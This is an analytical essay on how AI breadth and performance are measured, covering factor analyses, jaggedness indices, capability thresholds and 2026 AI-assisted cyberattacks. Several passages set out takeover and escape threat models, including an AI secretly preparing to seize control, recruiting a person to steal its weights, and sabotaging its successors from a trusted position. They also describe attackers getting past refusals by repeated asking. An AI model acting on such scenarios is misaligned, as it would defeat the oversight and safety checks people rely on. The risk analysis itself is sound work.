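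## Whether breadth and performance vary separately in current AI models

Rating generality and performance separately is only worthwhile if they vary separately in real systems. They plainly do when a protein model is compared with a chatbot. But most leading AI systems are general-purpose language models, and if the model that is best at mathematics is also best at law, coding and everything else, one score describes them about as well as two separate ratings. Analyses of benchmark scores mostly support using a single score. Yet these models are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, which is hard to show on one scale.

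### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Researchers have studied AI models with the method psychologists use to find the general factor, g, in people. Some use factor analysis itself, while others use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If this total, called the first component, accounted for all of the variation, a tester could calculate all of a model's scores from that one number.

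Early results differed. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three overlapping factors, for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor in a much larger sample. They thought it reflected achievement, or what models had learned, more than intelligence. The same year, Ruan and colleagues found a dominant first component and used it, along with a few smaller ones, to predict how models would do on other tasks, including work as agents.

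Most of the newer analyses also find one large factor, including Kearns's own study of open models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). A 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues, which used a looser rule for deciding how many factors to keep, is an exception.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
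|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | One factor with 66% of all variation |
| Maimon and others, 2026 | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% of all variation |
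| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component with 79% of all variation |

(Shared variation is the part that the tests have in common, so the 33% is not strictly comparable with the other figures.)

Zhu's study is the most careful of these, because Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and tested predictions. The scores come from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks represent paid work, such as professional assignments or tasks on a computer's command line. Zhu expected these four to form a factor of their own, but they did not. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden work benchmarks, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance, although it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees,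 which fitted the data less well. So one number gives most of the information about how these models compare, and a few more numbers probably add a little.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch analyzed the underlying data and found that the first component accounted for only about half of the variation. Epoch's tests are more varied than most, including video, computer-aided design and operating a desktop computer, which may explain the lower figure. A second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

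Epoch AI describes two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so a developer can't improve one skill without improving the rest. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for a grid of breadth and performance because in a contingent world a developer could choose to build a model that was superb at one thing and poor at others. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

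Krakauer argues that the general factor has started to weaken. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. However, the second group contains only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% figure is almost uninformative. When Krakauer added models one by one to a single sample, the share never fell below 90%.

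Krakauer also removes the first component from five benchmarks and finds that the remaining scores have an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialization. But because all five tests count about equally toward the component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be close to −0.25 whatever the data. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did simple arithmetic and coding, which suggests two modest groups of skills in addition to the general factor.

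### What a shared factor cannot show

A factor describes how models differ, so a weakness they all share can't show up in it. Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a test of managing long projects.

| Model | Mathematics | Managing projects |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 2% |
| Second | 50% | 5% |
| Third | 90% | 9% |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, and one component accounts for all the variation. Yet the third model is excellent at mathematics and nearly useless as a manager. If all three models had scored 0% on projects, that test would show no variation and would drop out of the analysis. *A Definition of AGI* gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage, so including that test would not have weakened a general factor based on those two models.

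The size of a factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Krakauer found that adjusting for release date reduced the first component from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor fell from 75% to 60% of shared variation, although the margin of error included no change. These adjustments may go too far, because they remove some of the real improvement in newer models. But models released in the same month probably differ in more ways than the unadjusted figures suggest.

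How strongly scores correlate also depends on the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. Most benchmarks measure abilities that developers are already trying to improve, and untested abilities can't lower the correlations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch's index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, even though it predicts most scores well. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

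The single scale fits much worse when human results are included. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people solve nearly all of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so a single score for each model or group cannot fit the results on both tests. The lab therefore gave each model and each human group four scores.

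| Ability | The best models in August 2026 compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Long tasks as an agent | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, since nobody had run these tests on the newest models |

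The four scores predicted held-out results much better than a single score did. But the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, so the lab had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on abstract puzzles. The lab also considers its first result to be evidence of wide recall more than of an ability to do science.

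AI models can therefore differ from one another mainly along one strong factor and still have an uneven profile compared with people. If there were only one factor, every model would follow the same path across the grid, passing tests in the same order as it improved. A tester could then predict a model's breadth from its overall score, but only after finding out where each task lies on the path. A grid adds little when deciding which of two language models is stronger. It adds more when judging which human jobs a model can do, because models reach the human standard at very different times in different fields.

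### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers noticed this unevenness long before language models. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning was easier to automate than basic perception. The current name comes from a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to AI. The AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later popularized the term "jagged intelligence".

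Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each task, a tester subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores. The result, z, shows how many standard deviations the model is above or below people. The tester caps z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's own z values:

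J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N ), where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values.

A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has a J of 0. Morris and colleagues illustrate the formula with two Google DeepMind models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the first version of ARC-AGI.

| Model | z in mathematics | z in visual puzzles | Average z | Jaggedness index J |
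|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is both stronger and smoother, because it improved most where the older model was weakest. Two tests are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues present the example only as an illustration. The comparison groups also differ, since AIME contestants are unusually good at mathematics and the people who tried the puzzles were not a group of experts. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indexes to about 2.0 and 1.3. The cap can also hide unevenness as models improve. A model that was 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another would get 3 for both, and J would be 0.

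Models can be uneven even within one kind of work. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many different ideas as possible in answer to 155 scientific questions. The models' scores correlated at 0.76 with their results on a similar test of general creativity, so the two skills were related but not interchangeable. The number of ideas also varied most from question to question among the strongest models. This pattern comes partly from the scoring, because a weak model that rarely produces more than a few ideas has little room to vary.

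### Explanations for jaggedness

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents tasks as points along a line. An AI model has the right answer at some randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. If a task x lies between known points a and b, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). This error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, so reliability rises and falls along the line.

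Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge, and the gaps to spans that sag more the longer they are. If spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Users likewise encounter a model's weak areas more often than you would expect from counting those areas. Doubling the number of supports everywhere cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters. This corresponds to a model that is more reliable overall, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones.

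Gans concludes that scaling up a model raises its average quality without making it less jagged, based on the assumption that new knowledge arrives at random. A developer who knew where the gaps were could put one extra support in the middle of each 8-meter span. The spans would then be 2, 4 and 4 meters, and the average span underfoot would fall to 3.6 meters. Doubling the supports everywhere would reduce it to 3.4 meters but require twice as many new supports. How jagged future models are may therefore depend on whether developers can find the gaps.

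An experiment with very small networks suggests how gaps arise in training. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained networks on a game where each board has five totals, but only the first helps predict what comes next. After training, a simple program could read the first total from a network's internal state with 97–98% accuracy, but the other four with only 5–10%. The networks had learned the part of a basic skill that was useful for their task, but not the rest. Their average error was tiny, yet on some specially built sequences their predicted probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points. Giving the networks exact totals removed many of the failures but not all, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

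*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes gaps in models' abilities to missing data. Models learn from human-made text and images, which record the results of thinking but seldom the process. Skills such as monitoring one's own work, changing strategy and learning throughout life leave few traces online. Developers rarely test for these skills either. Almost none of the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of three leading models from late 2025 required them. The paper proposes recording people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity as they work, and training models on those recordings.

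Mineault and colleagues give the example of an app for practicing chess endgames. Leading models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board but then filled it with impossible positions, even though the app already included software that could have checked them. The argument explains this kind of failure well, but parts of it are out of date. It cites the ARC-AGI tests as proof that models struggle with unfamiliar rules, and GPT-6 Astra has since matched people on ARC-AGI-3 without any recordings of brain activity.

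### Mathematics, biology and research judgment

The sharpest contrasts in late 2026 are within single models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It was also much better at hacking than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute switched off the models' safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported.

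Astra's leap in mathematics and hacking did not extend to biology. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the model's safety documentation, notes that Astra made no large gains over Sol on biology benchmarks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no clear jump in the next version. If one underlying ability drove performance in every field, the leap in mathematics and hacking should have brought a visible one in biology. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the models were already highly capable in biology and refusals to answer can hide ability.

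The gap is wider when models judge research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers rated proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points out of five above the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models did no better than guessing.

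The contrast with mathematics is less clear than it appears from the scores. GPT-6 Astra was not tested on *TASTE*, so the two results come from different models. The answers in *TASTE* are also opinions, unlike the answers to FrontierMath problems, and the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%.

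Some of the failure came from the setup. The prompt included the question that the proposals addressed, and models gave too much weight to how well the proposals answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A reader of the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal and that the best model had done little reasoning and no web searches. The early-stage project *TastyBench* also found models poor at a related task, predicting which papers would gather citations fastest, but cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

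These results fit the view that progress is fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answers, because developers can train models on those tasks at scale. They also illustrate how factor analysis can miss a weakness that models share. Nearly every model scored within the range expected from guessing on *TASTE*, so the differences between their scores are mostly noise, and adding the test to a leaderboard would barely change the general factor.

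### Whether the gaps are closing

Several well-known gaps have closed quickly. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average, according to R&D World.

Other gaps have lasted. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that models struggled to learn from experience. This result predates GPT-6 Astra and may already be out of date. Mineault and colleagues found a longer-lasting difference between people and models in how success declines as tasks get longer. The task length at which the best model succeeds half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the shape of the decline did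 not change. On their fitted curves, when tasks are ten times the length at which success is 50%, people still succeed about 20% of the time and models about 4%. However, the human curve combines many people, and a mix of strong and weak workers would produce a slow decline even if each person's success fell steeply.

A list of remaining gaps can't show whether models' performance is becoming more even across tasks. Researchers design new tests around whatever models still do badly, and Epoch AI suspects that tests that the best models fail also get more attention. So there will always be some recent benchmark with low scores, even if the average gap is shrinking. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

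### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a complete table of results from giving the same tests to models released at about the same time and to a representative sample of people. Researchers would have to choose the tests before knowing how AI does on them, and repeat the process with each new generation of models. If a single score predicted new results as well as several scores did, for people and models together, a grid would be unnecessary. If several scores kept predicting better, the differences between a model's z values would show whether its profile was becoming more even. Testers would need to remove the cap on scores, because otherwise progress beyond human level could make a model's profile look more even than it is.

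Such a table still wouldn't show whether the general factor is deep or contingent. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model, give one a lot of extra practice in a single field such as coding, and compare the two on skills the practice didn't cover. Improvement across those skills would support a single underlying ability. Epoch AI suggests a cheaper test: find an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what was in the training data.

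Tests of research judgment need more items and better answer keys. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with reviewers' scores for soundness. With that many items, the margin of error on a right-or-wrong score would be about 3 percentage points instead of 10. But the labels are still opinions. A stronger test would have researchers carry out both proposals in each pair and record which one produced the more useful result, so that both models and experts could be proved wrong.

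## Which combinations of breadth and performance make a system dangerous

An AI model can be far better than people at hacking but close to chance at judging research ideas, so its overall level is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. People who study AI risk disagree about which abilities matter. Some think only a system that excels at nearly everything is dangerous, while others think a single hazardous skill is enough. Others worry most about skill at AI research, because it could produce the other skills. Still others think even modest skill is dangerous if it is cheap and widely available. They disagree partly because they have different harms in mind, from machines taking power to a wave of ordinary crime.

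### High performance at everything

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a machine might take control from humanity by improving its own abilities, preparing in secret and acting openly only when people can no longer stop it. He lists six kinds of task that could give it an advantage: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money.

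A machine might need most of these skills at once because people would resist. They might catch it early if it could hack but not plan, and a machine that could plan but not earn money or persuade anyone would have few ways to act. Suppose a takeover has six stages, each requiring a different skill, and the machine has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If its chance at one stage is only 10%, the total falls to about 6%, so a general system's weakest skill would matter more than its average.

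*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, prepares for Exceptional AGI. This is the lower of the two general levels where the designers of DeepMind's grid had placed most existential risk. The plan leaves superintelligence for later work, on the assumption that abilities won't improve in large, sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort.

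Shah and colleagues also explain why high performance makes a system harder to control. Supervisors struggle to judge work better than their own, and this gets harder as the gap widens. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI to help people check other AI. They also want developers to treat a powerful model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case training has given it the wrong goals.

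However, the plan also treats weaker systems as potentially dangerous. To prevent misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, developers should test for particular dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if they find any. A model could need those safeguards long before it was an Exceptional AGI.

Hacking provides the best current evidence that one missing skill can hold a system back. The AI agents behind a wave of cyberattacks in fall 2026 worked quickly but were easy to detect, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the simulated company network GPT-6.2 Astra broke into had no security team, so the test didn't show whether the model could stay hidden, keep its access or do damage in a live network.

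But a system might make up for a missing skill by getting help. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. A trusted position could also make some skills unnecessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for extra precautions once a widely trusted AI system has a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Inside an AI company, such a system could influence how developers train its successors and distort the evidence about whether they are safe. It wouldn't need to raise money, win over the public or break in, because the company would already have given it access. This seriously weakens the claim that loss of control requires excellence at everything.

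### One hazardous skill

A machine could cause a catastrophe without taking power. A person who wants to release a pathogen or shut down a power grid may lack only the skill, which the machine could supply.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly follow this reasoning. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies and finds that their policies all set thresholds for specific capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives each of its critical thresholds from a path to severe harm, setting it at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause harm that way.

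The table compares the latest versions from three companies. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, DeepMind's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

| Field | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons | High and Critical levels | One threshold for helping people with basic technical training, another for replacing rare experts in developing new weapons |
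| Hacking | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm | High and Critical levels | No threshold |
| Manipulation | Exploratory threshold for changing beliefs and behavior on a large scale | Outside the framework | No threshold |
| AI research | One threshold for substantially speeding up progress, another for automating any research team | High and Critical levels for "AI self-improvement" | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress |
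| Escaping oversight | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control | Under study | Could carry out sabotage from a trusted position |

OpenAI applies two capability levels, High and Critical, separately in each of the three fields it tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these fields are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with a High capability. If the capability is Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

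None of these thresholds depends on a model's general level, its average score, or the share of human tasks it can do. The misuse thresholds mostly concern how much more harm people could do with the model than without it. A model that failed half the tasks in an AGI test could still cross one.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Astra's biology results didn't show a similar leap over the previous model, so a threshold based on its average performance could have come too late for hacking or too early for biology.

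Later tests of the released models supported the concern about hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into the simulated network was $168, and its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes. KBY Technologies reports that both Astra models did original security research, testing their own hypotheses and building their own tools. But a setup error gave them more initial access than the testers intended, and the NCSC cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

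Some of these attacks require more than one skill. A model that only designs proteins, for example, can help with only part of a biological attack. How broad a system must be to be dangerous depends on who is using it. A national weapons program might lack only one kind of expertise, while a beginner would need help with nearly every step. Anthropic's two biological thresholds reflect this difference. One concerns people with basic training who want to make known weapons, and the other well-funded teams that want to design new ones.

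A list of hazardous fields can also leave something out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. The three companies' lists also differ. DeepMind includes manipulation and OpenAI does not, while Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, the field in which AI has recently caused the most visible trouble. The strongest reason to keep some measure of generality in a safety framework is that a broad system could do harm in a field that no list includes, or by combining abilities that are harmless separately.

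Risk also depends on more than skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how well they test them (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The companies' thresholds are compatible with this, because they mark the point at which a model would be dangerous without safeguards.

### AI research as the source of other skills

In a modern version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, AI that does AI research helps build better AI, which then does the research even faster. More efficient methods also let a company run more copies on the same chips. Shah and colleagues consider this runaway loop plausible. If it happened, a model that was poor at biology and persuasion could soon lead to one that was excellent at both.

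Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft for models that are good at AI research than for those that could help with weapons or hacking. On a scale of security levels borrowed from the research organization RAND, it recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that reach its weapons, hacking or manipulation thresholds, level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, and level 4 for one that could automate any of Google's AI research teams. DeepMind warns that someone with such a model and "adequate computational resources" could quickly reach much more powerful capabilities. Anthropic likewise thinks that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

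An AI self-improvement loop accelerates if each gain makes a larger one possible. For example, a gain of 10 units might lead to a gain of 12, then 14.4, and so on. If the gains instead shrink from 10 to 8 to 6.4 and so on, their total never exceeds 50. Gains could shrink like this even with excellent AI researchers, if good ideas became harder to find faster than the researchers improved.

Experiments could also slow the loop. Suppose a project takes 10 weeks of thinking and programming and 10 weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 11 weeks instead of 20. Making that part a hundred times as fast would save less than one more week. A lab could shorten the wait with more chips or better-chosen experiments, but AI can't produce chips just by being good at research.

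In an example from Anthropic's policy, AI researchers would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace of AI progress if computing power kept growing at its usual rate. In a normal year, companies might use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement.

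Missing skills, such as judging research proposals, are another limit. People can choose the projects while AI does the rest, but the speed of their decisions may then limit the pace of the work. To remove this limit, a system would need judgment, engineering skill and the ability to manage long projects, so "AI research" covers a fairly broad set of skills within one profession.

Anthropic has given the most direct evidence that the loop may be starting. In November 2026 it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two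 statements are compatible, but the announcement is mostly a prediction by the people best placed to make one, and it doesn't show that an AI system has already set off a self-sustaining loop.

Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause limits outsiders' access to new skills, but it would not by itself stop a feedback loop, because the company could still use unreleased models for its own research.

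### Cheap and widely available skill

A modest skill can do a lot of harm if many people can use it many times. Suppose a team of expert hackers has time to attack only ten networks and breaks into half of them, or five. AI agents that succeed only 1% of the time but attack 10,000 networks would break into 100.

The cyberattacks of fall 2026 are the clearest real example. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how attackers combined cheap open models or illegally resold access with software that guides AI agents through an attack. Security professionals originally built this kind of software to test defenses. The NCSC found that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited known weaknesses that organizations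 should already have fixed.

The user needs little skill to carry out an attack. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker picked the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said at a conference that many attackers use older models because the models' safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start again and keep asking until it complies.

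Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the National Cyber Security Centre's view that the tools AI agents use give them no capability that a typical attacker lacks. But the agents search more thoroughly than people, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. These advantages increase the number of attacks without making any single attack more sophisticated.

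The timing also suggests that availability mattered. Over the summer, models from four leading companies had reached real systems during security tests. But in late September, attacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the record number of software patches (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The wave of attacks came as criminals adopted cheap tools, months after the strongest models' abilities had become clear. This evidence is only suggestive, since victims and investigators may take weeks to notice an attack. By December, some security companies were turning clients away for lack of capacity and blaming AI, although others disagreed (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

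The main weakness of this position is that the harm may be widespread without being catastrophic. The NCSC thinks that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Even 10,000 attempts will achieve little if every target has fixed the weakness that the agents look for. Hacking also suits repeated attempts unusually well, because an attacker loses almost nothing when one fails. A person trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and time for each attempt, so a low success rate is a much greater obstacle.

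However, cheap hacking tools may become more capable. Open models trail the best ones by about four to six months, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. The strongest hacking ability in its tests cost only $168 per success, although the developers' safeguards restrict public access to it. If an open model matched that ability, attackers would have a skill that was both exceptional and cheap. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be harder to detect, which would remove one of the defenders' main advantages.

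### General ability without a general agent

All four positions so far concern what a single system can do. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability could instead come from a collection of narrower systems, which he called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate, another might design machine parts, and others might develop new services when people asked for them. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, although no single service would have broad goals or skills.

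For example, if Ben, the student with six perfect scores and four zeros, worked with a student who scored 100% in the four subjects he failed, the pair would have full marks in all ten. An examiner who graded them separately would find two narrow specialists.

Drexler argues that developers could automate AI research with many specialized services, so a feedback loop wouldn't require an AGI that rewrites itself. He considers this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He also thinks it offers more opportunities for control, because people can give each service a limited task and use one service to check another's work. But his model still has "ample risks". Criminals could use the services, and developers could use them to build a dangerous general agent.

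An evaluator who tests each AI model alone could underestimate what it can do in combination with other models and software. In 2026, the software around a model can manage its memory, supply tools and decide when a person should step in, and it can turn an older model into a powerful hacking system. DeepMind also expects systems of models built into researchers' work to speed up AI research more than any one model will. Its framework tries to avoid underestimating models by testing them with the tools and extra computing power that a real user might add.

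The parts of these systems are not narrow in Drexler's sense, though, because the same language model can plan an attack, write the code and interpret the results. In the AI Security Institute's test, individual models both formed hypotheses and built tools, jobs that Drexler's scheme might give to separate services. The attacker in Argentina also gave the agent a broad goal and let it choose the steps, rather than giving it a limited task that people could check. Teams of agents made from general models support Drexler's claim that a system's ability can come from how its parts work together, but they don't show that narrow parts are enough. A better test would compare a team of specialized models with a single general model on the same long project, with the same budget.

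### The dangerous cells

The companies' thresholds don't use the percentiles of DeepMind's grid, so the rows in this table are approximate for every position except the first. If Drexler is right, an evaluator should rate a connected group of narrow systems as one general system.

| Position | Narrow systems that are dangerous | General systems that are dangerous | Information missing from the grid |
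|---|---|---|---|
| High performance at everything | None | Exceptional and Superhuman | Whether the system has human helpers or a trusted position |
| One hazardous skill | Expert and above in a hazardous field, or lower if users are beginners | Any level, if strong in a hazardous field | The field and the user's own skills |
| AI research | Expert and above in AI research | Any level, if strong in AI research | Computing power and the speed of experiments |
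| Cheap, widely available skill | Competent and above in a field where repeated attempts pay off, perhaps lower | Any level, if it has such a skill | Price, access and the quality of defenses |

A general model might rate only Emerging because it failed some everyday tasks. It would be outside the danger zone in the first row, but could be inside it in the other three rows if it were good at hacking or AI research.

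## How the choice of measure changes forecast dates

The way people rate AI systems has little effect on when one first causes a disaster. If criminals are going to use an AI agent to shut down a power grid in March 2028, they will do it whether evaluators rate the agent Emerging or Expert, or don't rate it. A rating could matter indirectly, for example if it led a regulator to block the agent's release. Measures affect forecasts because many forecasters predict when AI will reach a level such as "human-level AI" and treat that date as the start of the danger. If the level is a poor proxy for the disaster, the date will be wrong, and a better measure can correct it.

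A forecaster who works directly from evidence about an event doesn't need to adjust the forecast date for how AGI is measured. For example, someone who uses AI's results on hacking tests to predict when attacks on power grids will happen would arrive at the same date with or without DeepMind's table of performance and generality levels.

### An invented timetable

Suppose AI reaches expert level in five abilities in different years. The last column shows what happens if AI starts to speed up its own development in 2027 and halves the remaining time to expert level in each ability.

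| Ability | Expert level | Expert level if AI research halves the remaining waits |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2025 | 2025 |
| Cyberattack | 2026 | 2026 |
| AI research | 2027 | 2027 |
| Long-term planning | 2029 | 2028 |
| Social judgment | 2031 | 2029 |

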